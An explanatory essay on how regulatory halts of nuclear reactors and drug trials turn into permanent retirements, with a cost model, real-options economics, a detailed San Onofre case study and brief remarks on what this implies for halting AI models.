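# When Regulatory Halts of Reactors and Clinical Trials Became Permanent, and What This Implies for Halting AI

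## How a temporary halt becomes permanent

A regulatory halt is a stop in operation that a regulator orders, or agrees with the owner, and that is meant to end once the owner meets the restart conditions. These are whatever the owner must repair, show or pay before operation may resume. In the best-known cases, a nuclear reactor shuts down until its owner has dealt with a fault, or a clinical trial takes no new patients until its sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) has answered a safety concern.

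Many halted reactors and trials restart, but some never do, even though no regulator decided to close them. Their owners concluded that meeting the conditions for restarting would cost too much, take too long or remain too uncertain, and retired them permanently. A halt that is temporary in law but ends use in practice is a de facto withdrawal. Governments have begun to halt AI systems too, and this history bears on whether strict restart standards would take AI models out of use without anyone choosing to ban them.

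### Who decides each step

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. Under its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2025) can demand immediate action, up to a shutdown, if a breach of its rules is so serious that the plant no longer adequately protects the public, or if a breach casts doubt on the owner's ability to provide that protection. The NRC's strongest instrument is the order, a written directive that can modify, suspend or revoke a licence. An order takes effect immediately, without a prior hearing, where public health or safety requires it.

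Often the owner shuts down the plant without an NRC order, and the NRC sends a confirmatory action letter recording what the owner has agreed to do. The NRC calls this a "voluntary agreement", but it expects the owner to comply and will consider an order if the owner does not. In the 1990s, the owners of the Salem, Millstone and Cooper plants shut down their own reactors but could not restart them without the NRC's approval.

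ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2017) describes one such letter, about the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The owner, Entergy, pledged action plans in seven areas, including safety culture, operating standards and engineering. Entergy had to tell the NRC in writing when it had finished, if it meant to change the programme, or if it fell behind schedule. The NRC kept its power to issue further orders.

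The NRC has a separate procedure for reactors in a long shutdown. *Oversight of Operating Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition with Performance Problems* (2001) set criteria for supervising these plants and for recording the steps that lead to approval for restart. A later edition, *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), took effect in October 2023. The procedure is meant to return a plant to operation, and the owner decides whether to go through it.

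The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can likewise halt drug trials. A sponsor that wants to give an unapproved drug to people files an investigational new drug application, or IND, which may cover several trials. A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay or suspend a trial under the IND. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* page lists the grounds for a hold, which include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, too little information to assess the risks and, for later-stage trials, a design that clearly cannot meet the trial's stated aims. During a hold the sponsor may not recruit new patients, and patients already in the trial normally come off the drug unless the FDA allows them to stay on it for their own safety.

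The head of the relevant FDA review division usually orders the hold, by telephone if necessary, and the agency must explain it in writing within 30 days. The sponsor must then answer every deficiency in a "complete response." The FDA has 30 days to review that response, and the trial stays stopped until the agency gives notice that it may proceed. These deadlines apply only to the FDA, and its review period does not begin until the response is complete, so much of a long hold is likely to be time the sponsor spends gathering evidence or deciding whether to continue.

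Roles are divided in much the same way at both agencies. The regulator decides whether to order a halt, what conditions the owner must meet and whether to permit a restart, while the owner decides whether to pursue one. Neither agency can make a company repair a reactor it no longer wants or finish a trial it has lost interest in, and neither exists to protect the owner's finances. The NRC's policy requires staff to consult the commissioners before an action that involves weighing the dangers of not operating against the dangers of continuing to operate, but this comparison doesn't include the owner's losses.

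### Four ways a halt can end

| Outcome | Who takes the deciding step | For a reactor | For a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The regulator gives permission and the owner uses it | The plant runs as before | The trial resumes as planned |
| Return in reduced form | The owner proposes or accepts limits, and the regulator agrees | The plant runs at lower power, or only one of its units runs | The trial resumes with a lower dose or fewer groups of patients |
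| Retirement | The owner | The owner ends operation for good and prepares to dismantle the plant | The sponsor drops the trial |
| Revocation | The regulator | The NRC revokes the licence | The FDA terminates the IND |

Retirement and revocation both permanently end a reactor's operation or a trial. A regulator must state and defend its reasons for revoking permission, while an owner can decide to retire a reactor or trial on financial grounds alone.

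Revoking permission for a drug trial involves several steps under eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*. The FDA generally tries informal talks or a clinical hold before it proposes to terminate the investigational new drug application (IND). The sponsor then has 30 days to correct or explain the problem, and can ask for a hearing if the FDA rejects the explanation. After termination, the sponsor must end every trial under the IND and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. If the danger is immediate and substantial, the FDA can terminate the IND without these preliminary steps, but it may reinstate the IND if the sponsor later shows that the danger has gone.

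The same rules allow a revocation when an owner stops responding. If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA may move the IND to inactive status. The sponsor can still revive it by submitting an amended protocol, the plan for how a trial will run. Under FindLaw's *§ 21.312.45 Inactive status*, a copy of the neighbouring rule, trials may then resume after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a hold. After five years of inactivity the FDA may propose termination, and a sponsor that does not reply within 30 days loses the IND. The formal termination could therefore come six years or more after the sponsor lost interest. Such a case is better counted as a retirement, even if the last document in the file is a termination.

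An owner can still decide to restart a retired reactor, but it then faces new restart conditions. In April 2025 the NRC (2025) issued a manual chapter on supervising a reactor that its owner has begun to decommission and now wants to operate again. The NRC's *Crane Clean Energy Center/Three Mile Island Unit 1 Restart Inspection Plan* applies that chapter to a Pennsylvania reactor whose owner had already removed the fuel and certified that operation had permanently ended.

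### The owner's calculation

Whether to seek a restart is at bottom a comparison between what the plant could still earn and what it would cost to get it running. A simple version needs seven quantities:

- v, the monthly gain from operating, after running costs
- L, the remaining useful life in months, counted from the day of the halt
- d, the delay in months before operation can resume
- p, the chance that the regulator gives permission
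- F, the cost of the repair
- E, the cost of proof, meaning the tests, analyses and paperwork that show operation to be safe
- k, the monthly holding cost, which is what the owner spends to keep the halted plant ready to resume

F and E are separate because an owner can fix a fault and still be unable to show that the fix is safe. Producing the evidence to meet the burden of proof often takes separate engineers and additional months.

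Suppose the plant has a fixed end date, such as the expiry of a licence, so that the owner never gets back the months it loses to the halt. Suppose also that money next year counts the same as money today, and that the owner must spend F and E before it knows whether permission will come. If permission comes after d months, the plant has L − d months left, worth v each. Permission comes only with chance p, so the expected gain is p·v·(L − d). Against that the owner sets the repair, the proof and d months of holding cost. Retirement counts as zero, and seeking a restart pays if

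p·v·(L − d) − F − E − k·d > 0

Setting the left side to zero and solving for d gives the crossover point, the length of delay beyond which retiring is cheaper than continuing to seek a restart:

d* = (p·v·L − F − E) / (p·v + k)

The numerator is what a restart would be worth if permission came immediately. The denominator is what each month of delay costs the owner in lost expected earnings and holding costs.

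A hypothetical reactor gains $10 million a month when running and has nine years (108 months) left. Its owner estimates that the chance of permission to restart is 0.8, that repair and proof will together cost $200 million, and that holding the reactor idle will cost $20 million a month. (The holding cost can exceed the monthly gain because the gain is what remains after paying the staff, and an idle plant keeps most of its staff but has nothing to sell.) With no delay, seeking a restart would have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 × 108 − 200 = $664 million. Each month of delay reduces that by 8 + 20 = $28 million, so it reaches zero after 664 / 28, or about 24 months. The owner should therefore seek a restart if the expected delay is one year, but retire the reactor at once if it is three.

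A fine is small compared with these sums. The NRC's base penalty for the most serious class of violation at a power reactor is $360,000, which equals about thirteen hours of holding costs for the hypothetical reactor.

Real owners make this kind of comparison. In Southern California Edison's *Edison Conference Call on San Onofre Shutdown (Transcript)* (2013), the head of the utility's parent company estimated that by the end of that year, restarting the San Onofre plant in California would no longer be the cheapest option. His estimate included the costs of replacement power and of keeping the plant ready. In the formula above, replacement power belongs in v because a running plant avoids that expense. A utility also has to buy that power after retiring a plant, so including it in k as well would count it twice.

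### What moves the crossover point

The table takes the invented reactor, with its crossover point of 24 months, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Crossover if halved | Crossover if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly gain, v | $10m | 10 months | 42 months |
| Remaining life, L | 108 months | 8 months | 55 months |
| Chance of permission, p | 0.8 | 10 months | 29 months (at certainty, p = 1) |
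| Repair and proof, F + E | $200m | 27 months | 17 months |
| Holding cost, k | $20m | 37 months | 14 months |

The cost of repair and proof affects the result least in this example, though it tends to get the headlines. Doubling it shortens the delay the owner can bear by seven months, while halving the remaining life shortens it by more than fifteen. Age is therefore a strong predictor of retirement in the model. With 25 months left, the reactor would not be worth restarting even if permission came immediately. A product with a very short life, such as an AI model that its developer will soon replace, starts close to that position. A low chance of permission has the same effect as low profits, because p and v enter the model only multiplied together. A regulator that leaves an owner unsure of getting permission can therefore weaken the case for restarting as much as a slump in electricity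 prices.

A regulator's demand for more proof can make a restart more likely to succeed but less worth attempting, because in practice it changes the cost, the delay and the chance of permission together. Suppose the owner expects a delay of 12 months, which makes the attempt worth $328 million, and the regulator then asks for one more test. The test costs $50 million, adds eight months and raises the chance of permission from 0.8 to 0.9. The value of the attempt falls to $142 million. The extra eight months reduce it by $224 million through holding costs and lost earnings, far more than the cost of the test, while the better odds add back only $88 million.

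The decision also depends on when the owner learns how long the delay will be. Money already spent can't be recovered, so at each review the owner should compare only the costs and gains still to come. Suppose the regulator tells the invented owner to expect another 12 months, and repeats this every year, while the $200 million of work waits. The attempt is worth $328 million at the start, $232 million after one year, $136 million after two and $40 million after three. Its value turns negative only at the fourth anniversary. By then the owner has spent $960 million on holding costs and the plant is still halted, whereas an owner who knew the true delay at the start would have retired the plant immediately. The date on which a company retires a halted plant is therefore a poor guide to where its crossover point was at the beginning.

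The formula also leaves out interest. If the owner discounts future money at 8 percent a year and pays for the repair and the proof at the start, the crossover point for the invented reactor falls from 24 months to about 16, because the costs come before the earnings. Dismantling costs are missing too. Without discounting they cancel, since the owner eventually pays them either way, but with discounting they give the owner some reason to delay retirement. Finally, the formula assumes that the owner pays all of its own costs. A utility that can recover holding costs from its customers will wait longer than the formula predicts.

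### The value of waiting

The formula's larger omission is the owner's ability to wait and learn more before deciding. It assumes that the owner chooses once, based on average expectations. The ability to wait matters because retirement is hard to undo. Economists call its value "option value", and the study of it in business decisions "real options".

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the idea with a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386 in today's money. The extra $86 is the value of being able to see the price before deciding.

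Retiring a reactor, like building one, is an irreversible step that the owner can usually postpone. Suppose the invented reactor faces a delay of either 12 or 48 months, with equal chances. The average is 30 months, which is past the crossover point. Committing to a restart on that basis would lose $176 million, so the formula favors retirement. Now suppose the owner will learn after three months which delay it faces, and can put off spending the $200 million until then. Waiting costs $60 million. If the delay is the short one, the restart is worth $388 million from that date. If it is the long one, the owner retires the reactor and loses nothing more. On average, the plan is worth half of $388 million minus the $60 million cost of waiting, or $134 million. An owner that considered only the average delay would therefore retire a reactor that was worth keeping for three more months.

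Waiting is worthwhile only if holding the plant until the news arrives costs less than the chance of good news multiplied by what a restart would then be worth. In the example, an owner should retire the plant immediately if holding it costs more than about $38 million a month, even though the plant may be good. If the news took nine months instead of three, the limit would drop to about $27 million a month. An early and reliable statement of how long a review will take is therefore worth money to an owner, even if it doesn't shorten the review. Pindyck writes that the value of waiting should affect an investment decision less when there is less time to delay and when delay costs more.

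Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out a fuller version in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their model, a firm can invest, mothball (stop operating but keep the equipment), reactivate or scrap, and it makes each move when the price of its product crosses a threshold. *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, by Martin and Brandão, applies this model to drillships, large vessels that drill for oil in deep water. Many drillships had no work after the oil price crash of 2014, and in December 2018, 52 of the 109 in the world fleet were laid up.

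Martin and Brandão put the running cost of a drillship at $125,000 a day and the upkeep of an idle one at $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. Reactivation costs $60 million, and a scrapyard pays about $31 million. They took these costs from industry websites, so their results depend on the accuracy of those estimates. Under the best policy they calculate, the owner keeps a working ship running until its daily revenue falls to about $69,000, well below running cost, but does not reactivate an idle ship until daily revenue reaches about $203,000. Scrapping makes sense only if daily revenue is below about $61,000.

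The market rate at the time was about $114,000, inside the gap. At that rate, the owner of a working ship should keep running it and the owner of an idle ship should leave it idle, even though the ship and the market are the same. This is probably the model's most useful result for regulatory halts, because a halt puts a plant's owner in the position of the idle ship's owner. The plant must now be good enough to justify starting it, which is a harder test than being good enough to keep running. A reactor that its owner would have run for another ten years can fail that test without having become any worse.

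The gap between the stopping and restarting prices depends largely on the cost of switching. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, gives the example of a firm whose product costs 20 to make, and which pays 144 to start production and 144 to stop. It should stop when the price falls to about 11 and start only when the price reaches about 32. If starting and stopping each cost 1 instead, the two prices are about 19 and 21. Restart conditions add to the cost of starting, so costlier conditions raise the price at which a halted plant is worth reviving. Uncertainty also widens the gap. With switching costs of 144 and four times the volatility, the firm stops at about 7 and starts at about 49.

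Mothballing a drillship makes sense only when the costs are low and the market is volatile. Martin and Brandão calculate that once upkeep passes about $7 million a year, less than a third above their starting figure, the owner does better to scrap the ship. A reactivation cost above about $85 million has the same effect. In their results, mothballing is also worthwhile only when yearly volatility exceeds roughly 30 percent, because an owner who expects a steady market has little reason to wait.

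No single rule covers every owner. Zervos, Oliveira and Duckworth (2016), in *An Investment Model with Switching Costs and the Option to Abandon*, studied a project that its managers can open, close or abandon for good, and proved that the best strategy can take eight forms, depending on the model's parameters. Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, found that a firm that is still operating but close to giving up may leave for good if the price falls and, oddly, may mothball if the price rises. This is probably because a higher price makes the chance of coming back worth the upkeep.

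These models probably make a regulatory halt look easier on the owner than it is. The drillship owner in the model can restart whenever the price is right, and its ship never wears out. A reactor owner needs permission to restart, and each month of waiting brings the end of its licence closer. Cheap mothballing is also harder to arrange. Ship owners can choose between "warm" lay-up, with the vessel ready to work, and "cold" lay-up, with the whole crew gone. Cold lay-up costs less each month but more to reverse. A reactor owner that hopes to restart promptly cannot easily choose the cold option, because letting its trained operators go would lower the holding cost but make restarting slower and more expensive.

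## San Onofre: a restart plan overtaken by delay

The San Onofre nuclear plant stands on the California coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Its last two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, stopped in January 2012. Southern California Edison, which ran the plant and owned 78 percent of it, asked the NRC for permission to restart one of them, then retired both in June 2013 before the NRC had answered. Edison also said publicly when its crossover point would come, which owners rarely do.

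San Onofre produced about 8 percent of the electricity generated in California, enough for 2.3 million households, according to Davis and Hausman (2015) in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*.

### New steam generators that wore out

Each reactor at San Onofre had two steam generators, vessels containing thousands of thin U-shaped tubes. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flowed through the tubes and boiled separate water outside them, producing steam that drove a turbine. The tube walls kept the radioactive water in, so a worn tube was a safety problem as well as a mechanical one.

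The original steam generators had run for nearly thirty years, and their tubes were cracking and corroding. Ted Craver, the head of Southern California Edison's parent company, said on a conference call on 7 June 2013 that without replacements one reactor would have had to close in 2012 and the other in 2015. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the new generators with a tougher alloy that conducts heat less well, so each one needed more tubes. Unit 2 was back at full power with its new generators in May 2010, and Unit 3 in March 2011.

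An NRC rule lets an owner change a plant without amending its licence if the change passes a list of safety tests. Edison decided that the new design passed, although it obtained a narrower amendment in 2009 for some of the rules on tube integrity. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Resolving Issues Referred by the Commission in CLI-12-20)* (2013), a ruling by three judges from the NRC's internal tribunal, lists considerable differences from the old design. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes (377 more than the old ones), a different kind of tube support, and no central cylinder to brace the plate that holds the tubes.

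On 31 January 2012, operators shut down Unit 3 after radiation alarms led them to a tube leaking about 82 gallons a day. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling. Edison found that more than 150 tubes in each of Unit 3's generators had rubbed against their neighbours. Over 100 in each had lost at least 35 percent of their wall thickness, the point at which the owner must plug a tube and stop using it. According to an expert for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, eight tubes failed pressure tests in March. In Unit 2, only one pair of tubes had rubbed together.

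The cause in Unit 3 was fluid-elastic instability. Any tube in a fast flow vibrates a little, because the flow feeds energy into it. The tube also loses energy to its supports and the fluid around it. Below a critical flow speed, it can lose energy as fast as it gains it, so the vibration stays small. Above that speed, the tube gains more energy with each swing than it can lose, so the swings grow until it strikes the next tube, which may then become unstable too.

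Three conditions combined to make the tubes in Unit 3 vibrate. The steam moved very fast in places, it was unusually dry and so damped vibration less than wet steam would, and the metal bars meant to steady the tubes pressed on them too weakly. The tubes swung within the plane of their own U shape, which Edison said had never happened before in this type of generator. Mitsubishi had checked the design only for vibration out of that plane.

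Unit 2 had generators of the same design. Edison attributed the difference in wear to small manufacturing variations. It thought Mitsubishi had built Unit 3's generators closer to the specification, which left their tubes with less support. Edison's contractors disagreed about Unit 2. One blamed random vibration in two tubes that were too close together, while others assumed that the instability could occur there at full power. Because the steadying bars hold the tubes less firmly as the bars wear, Unit 2's better condition was weak evidence that it would stay that way.

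### The letter and the restart plan

On 23 March 2012 Edison sent the NRC a list of things it would do before restarting. Four days later the NRC recorded them in a confirmatory action letter. Under its terms, neither reactor could restart until NRC staff had reviewed Edison's work and given permission.

On 3 October 2012, Edison submitted its plan to restart Unit 2 only. It had plugged about 3 percent of the tubes, including many that showed little wear but sat where Unit 3's tubes had failed. It proposed to run the reactor at 70 percent power and to stop within 150 days to inspect every tube. The steam would be wetter at lower power, and Edison calculated that at 70 percent the conditions would match those in other plants' generators, which had not had the problem.

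Edison limited the run to five months so that, if the calculations were wrong, the tubes would probably not have time to wear through before the inspection. If the inspection went well, Edison planned to keep running Unit 2 at 70 percent and perhaps raise the power later. Unit 3 was in much worse condition, and Edison told the board in 2013 that the NRC was unlikely to finish reviewing it for several years. Even a successful restart of Unit 2 would therefore have restored only about 35 percent of the plant's former output.

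NRC staff sent Edison 72 questions between December 2012 and March 2013. They also found that the restart plan conflicted with the licence, which required the tubes to stay sound "over the full range of normal operating conditions". For Unit 2, that range went up to 100 percent power. In March, Edison responded with an analysis concluding that the tubes would hold at full power for another eleven months. In April, it also asked for a temporary licence amendment that would limit Unit 2 to 70 percent power and require evidence of sound tubes only up to that level.

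### Why the board called the review a licence amendment

The Atomic Energy Act lets anyone whose interests may be affected by a licence amendment ask for a hearing, a trial-like proceeding where opponents can present evidence. Friends of the Earth petitioned for one in June 2012, arguing that the restart review was in effect a licence amendment. Nearly five months later, the NRC's commissioners referred the question to the licensing board, which ruled on 13 May 2013.

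Edison and the NRC staff wanted the board to consider only the letter of March 2012. The judges agreed that the four-page letter alone did not amend the licence, but they thought the commissioners had asked about the whole process that began with the letter and would end with a restart. They cited a 1995 federal appeals court ruling that the right to a hearing depends on the substance of what the NRC does, whatever the NRC calls it. On that view, the board had to decide whether Unit 2 could run as Edison proposed and still comply with its existing licence, and it found three separate reasons why it could not.

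- Edison proposed to run at no more than 70 percent because it could not rely on the tubes at full power over time, while the licence required sound tubes across the whole range.
- The safety analysis behind the licence assumed that the design had ruled out this kind of vibration. Unit 3 had shown that assumption to be false for the new generators, which put them outside what the NRC had licensed.
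- The plan was in effect an experiment. Edison would run the reactor briefly on the strength of a theory, then open the generators to see whether the theory was right. NRC rules require an amendment for tests that depart from the methods in the plant's safety analysis.

The first reason was the most concrete but also the easiest to fix, since Edison had already applied for an amendment on that point. The other two had broader consequences, because they would have required the NRC to license the generators again, this time accounting for the new kind of wear. Edison argued that its plan changed only the inputs to the safety analysis, not the method. The judges replied that the method had to change because it had failed to protect Unit 3's tubes.

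Some precedents supported the other side. In 1985 a federal appeals court let the NRC lift the suspension of a reactor at Three Mile Island and impose restrictions on it without amending its licence, because the existing licence already allowed the reactor to operate within those restrictions. *NRC Staff's Motion to Vacate the Licensing Board's Full Initial Decision, LBP-13-07* (2013) added that earlier cases had judged steps the staff had already taken, whereas the staff had approved nothing at San Onofre. Edison warned that owners would hesitate to agree to confirmatory action letters if the letters could lead to a public hearing. The board thought San Onofre was too unusual a case to have that effect.

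The ruling made the restart date harder to predict, though it did not forbid a restart. Four days later, NRC chairman Macfarlane (2013) said in *Statement of NRC Chairman Allison M. Macfarlane* that the agency still had to finish its inspections, its technical review of the tubes and its review of the April amendment request. She gave no completion date. The parties had until 7 June to appeal to the commissioners, and the NRC staff planned to appeal that day. At about eight that morning, Edison's chief nuclear officer called a senior NRC official to say that the company would not seek to restart either reactor.

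The staff then asked the commissioners to vacate the ruling, which would cancel its legal effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) did so because the dispute had become moot now that no one wanted to restart the plant. The commissioners followed their usual practice and took no position on whether the board had been right. The NRC therefore never decided whether the restart needed a hearing or whether Edison's plan was safe.

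### Edison's arithmetic

Craver explained the decision to reporters on the day of the retirement. Edison had compared two options for the nine years left on the licence. In the first, Unit 2 would run at 70 percent until 2022 and Unit 3 would stay shut. In the second, both units would close and Edison would buy the power on the market. Restarting Unit 2 was cheaper in total, leaving aside who would pay.

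That advantage shrank with every day of delay, and Edison estimated it would be gone around the end of 2013. Craver expected the NRC review and the legal challenges after it to last until late 2014 or later.

Edison did not publish the inputs behind its date, but the crossover formula from the previous section allows a rough reconstruction. Davis and Hausman put the plant's operating and maintenance costs at about $350 million a year, or $29 million a month. If retirement would have avoided all of that, permission was certain, and no repair bills remained, seven months of waiting would have cost about $203 million. For the crossover to fall at seven months, running Unit 2 for the remaining 101 months would have had to save the same amount compared with buying the power, or only about $2 million a month.

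These crude figures suggest that the restart plan had little remaining value. Half the plant would stay shut, the other half would run at reduced power, and staff and security costs do not fall in proportion to output. Market conditions had also become worse for nuclear plants. Davis and Hausman report that peak wholesale electricity prices in the United States fell by about half in real terms between 2007 and 2012, mainly because natural gas became cheap.

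The end of 2013 was a deadline only when Edison looked ahead from that spring. If Edison had waited until December and then learned that permission to restart was a few weeks away, it should have carried on, whatever it had already spent. Retiring the plant in June made sense because Edison expected the wait to continue long past December.

A reporter asked whether Edison had considered replacing the steam generators again and running the plant for another thirty years. Craver said that new ones would have to pay for themselves within the nine years left on the licence, and would not. He gave no price for a new set, but Edison had spent $602 million on its share of the set that failed. Spread over nine years, that is $5.6 million a month before interest.

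The nine-year limit depended partly on Edison's judgement, since owners can apply for a longer licence. Another reporter pointed out that the NRC had never refused a renewal. Craver replied that an application would cost about $150 million and take three to five years or more. He expected renewal to be harder than usual because of the Fukushima accident of 2011, new demands for earthquake studies in California and San Onofre's own troubles. Twenty more years would have changed the financial case for new generators, but Edison would have had to order them long before it knew whether the licence would be renewed.

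### What retirement saved and what it moved

Craver said Edison was paying a "double cost" because it had to buy replacement power and also keep the plant ready to restart. But Edison would need the replacement power even if it retired the plant.

| Cost | If Edison waited | If Edison retired the plant | What retirement did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement power during the wait | Edison buys it | Edison buys it | Saved nothing, but changed who was likely to pay |
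| Staff and upkeep for a restart | Continues | Mostly ends | Saved most of it |
| Guarding the site and its used fuel | Continues | Continues | Saved little |
| The $2.1 billion already invested | Already spent | Already spent | Saved nothing, but left a loss to divide |
| Cheaper power from Unit 2 until 2022 | Possible | Lost | Added a cost |

The main saving was in staff and upkeep. San Onofre had about 1,500 employees at the time of the call. Edison planned to cut that number to about 600 within a couple of months, and to 400 once the NRC approved lighter security and emergency plans.

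Edison's crossover date may still have been right. Craver described a comparison of total costs, and if Edison counted purchased power in both totals, that cost cancelled out for the months of waiting. He also mentioned the lost days of operation, which belong in the calculation. But as a public explanation, "double cost" made waiting sound more expensive than it was for California as a whole.

Shareholders also risked having to pay for replacement power. The California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that sets electricity rates, had been investigating the outage since October 2012 and could refuse to let Edison charge customers for that power. By June 2013 Edison had spent $529 million on it since the start of 2012, and might have to refund what it had collected from customers to cover the cost. Craver said that in past cases shareholders no longer faced this risk once the plant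 closed. When customers stop paying for a plant as a working asset, the utility stops earning a return on it, and customers cover power bought on the market as an ordinary expense.

Besides cutting costs, retirement therefore relieved Edison's shareholders of a risk, though it didn't reduce what anyone paid for electricity. Replacement power had cost Edison $264 million since November 2012, or very roughly $35 million a month. If the company saw a one-in-four chance (a figure invented for illustration) that the state would make shareholders pay, each further month of waiting carried an expected cost to them of about $9 million. Even with a much smaller chance, that expected cost would have exceeded the $2 million a month that Unit 2 might have saved.

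### Who paid in the end

The state commission first divided the costs in November 2014, when it approved a settlement between the utilities, two consumer advocates, a union group and Friends of the Earth. Administrative judges Darling and Dudney (2014) estimated in *Decision Approving Settlement Agreement as Amended and Restated by Settling Parties* that customers would pay about $3.3 billion over ten years. That covered all the replacement power bought since January 2012 and the plant's remaining value, excluding the failed generators. Shareholders stopped recovering the cost of those generators from February 2012. They also absorbed about $99 million of overspending in 2012 and accepted a return of less than 3 percent on the rest of the plant. Customers received refunds and credits of about $1.45 billion.

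Customers paid for all the replacement power, so the loss Edison had feared in June 2013 did not happen. Edison could not have known that at the time, and its shareholders gave up other money in the settlement. The settlement also ended the investigation before the state had decided whether Edison shared the blame for the faulty design.

The settlement did not last. In February 2015 Edison disclosed that one of its executives had met the president of the state commission in Warsaw in March 2013 and discussed how rates should cover costs after the shutdown. The commission fined Edison $16.74 million for this and other unreported contacts, and for misleading it. The meeting shows that Edison was already thinking about how to divide the losses seven weeks before the licensing board's ruling. That doesn't prove Edison had decided to retire the plant, because the costs of the 2012 outage had to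 be divided either way.

*Decision on the January 30, 2018 Joint Motion for Adoption of Settlement* (Houck, 2018) set out a revised deal under which customers stopped paying once the remaining balance had fallen to $775 million, which Houck expected to have happened in December 2017. Edison agreed to bear that whole sum by reimbursing San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), the plant's second-largest owner, for its $151 million share (RadWaste Monitor). The state commission approved the deal unanimously in July 2018 (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Its only change was to drop a $25 million research programme on greenhouse gases (The San Diego Union-Tribune, *State regulators approve San Onofre nuclear settlement, trimming $750M from original deal*, 2018). SDG&E (2018) announced that the settlement was final on 3 August.

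The Los Angeles Times (2018) earlier reported that the closure would cost a total of $4.7 billion, with customers paying 70 percent under the first settlement. Subtracting $775 million leaves customers paying about $2.5 billion, a little over half of the total.

The owners sought billions of dollars from Mitsubishi, which had built the generators, but recovered very little. In March 2017 an arbitration panel found by two votes to one that Mitsubishi had broken its contract, but held that the contract capped its liability. The panel awarded the owners $125 million on top of $45 million Mitsubishi had already paid, and ordered them to pay $58 million towards Mitsubishi's legal costs. The net gain of $112 million, before the owners' own legal bills, was about 2 percent of the cost of the closure. The utilities kept nearly all of it under the second settlement, whereas the first would have shared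 any net recovery equally with customers. The owners also had insurance against outages, and kept 5 percent of the net insurance proceeds and some money for legal costs.

### What the closure cost the power system

Davis and Hausman studied which power stations had made up for the loss of San Onofre. Comparing 2011 with 2012 directly would have been misleading because 2012 was dry and California's dams produced much less electricity, so they measured how each gas-fired station had responded to changes in demand before the closure. They then used that pattern to predict how it would respond to the loss of a large nuclear plant. Where a station's output differed from the prediction, another factor, such as congested power lines, was affecting it.

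They found that gas-fired stations inside California replaced most of the lost power. This raised the cost of generation by $350 million in the first twelve months, or 13 percent of the state's total. Most of the increase came from burning more gas. About a fifteenth came from limits on the power lines between northern and southern California, which forced costlier stations near Los Angeles and San Diego to run at busy times. *Electricity-market price and nuclear power plant shutdown*, a separate analysis of hourly prices, estimated that the shutdown raised prices in the state's real-time market by $6 to $9 per megawatt-hour.

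Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 9 million tons in the same twelve months, which Davis and Hausman compare to putting 2 million more cars on the road. They value the damage at almost $320 million. The extra cost of generation was about equal to the cost of running San Onofre, so they conclude that closing the plant probably made sense for its owners, but that the case for closing it is less clear when emissions are included.

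Both estimates measure the effect of the halt more than that of the retirement, because they cover the twelve months after Unit 3 stopped in January 2012, which ended before Edison gave up on a restart. The retirement itself ended the chance of running Unit 2 at 70 percent power, or about 35 percent of the plant's old output. Scaling the carbon estimate in proportion, that would have avoided about 3 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, worth about $112 million at the paper's valuation.

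Adding this benefit to the earlier reconstruction raises Unit 2's monthly value from about $2 million to $11 million and moves the crossover point from seven months to about thirty, or the end of 2015. Waiting until the end of 2014 for permission would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of getting it was slightly better than even. The calculation assumes that gas prices and emissions would have stayed at their 2012 levels. Still, the restart may have remained worthwhile for California even after the delay made it a bad bargain for Edison.

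### Regulation, defective equipment or Edison's own choice

Edison blamed the closure on uncertainty. By June 2013 the NRC had been reviewing its restart plan for eight months, and the board's ruling had opened the way to a hearing and then to appeals. Craver called the ruling "very definitive for us". The Breakthrough Institute's *San Onofre Nuclear Closure to Boost State Carbon Emissions by 8 Million Tons* likewise argues that the plant could have survived without the delays. The timing supports this account, because the commissioners had taken nearly five months just to pass the hearing question to the board. Edison had seven months left, and it had good reason to doubt that the commissioners could hear an appeal and the staff could finish its review in that time. But a few months of delay could close the plant only because the damage to the generators had already removed most of its value.

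Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another environmental group, began their argument with that damage. Equipment meant to last for decades had failed in Unit 3 within a year, in a way no one had seen in this type of generator, and Edison wanted to test its explanation on a working reactor near two large cities. In their *Joint Answer* to the request to vacate the ruling, Friends of the Earth and NRDC (2013) argued that public hearings on licence changes help preserve the safety margins of the original licence. They called the retirement Edison's "voluntary and unilateral decision", since the company could have applied for the amendments it needed.

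They could also say that Edison had brought much of the delay on itself. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (2013) suggested that the hearings might have been over by June 2013 if Edison had accepted them from the start instead of spending eleven months disputing whether they were required. An opinion piece in the same paper (Los Angeles Times, 2013) argued that a full NRC review of the new generators would probably have caught the flaws before Edison installed them. Craver doubted this because the failure was the first of its kind. He may well have been right, since reviewers tend to look for problems they already know about, but Edison's own engineers had questioned Mitsubishi about steam flow and the steadying bars years earlier and had accepted its assurances.

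The environmental groups also had an interest in delay. NRDC welcomed the retirement, and a group that wants a plant closed benefits from a long hearing even if it loses. The board's unanimous ruling shows that the legal claim was serious, but not that a hearing would have made Unit 2 safer.

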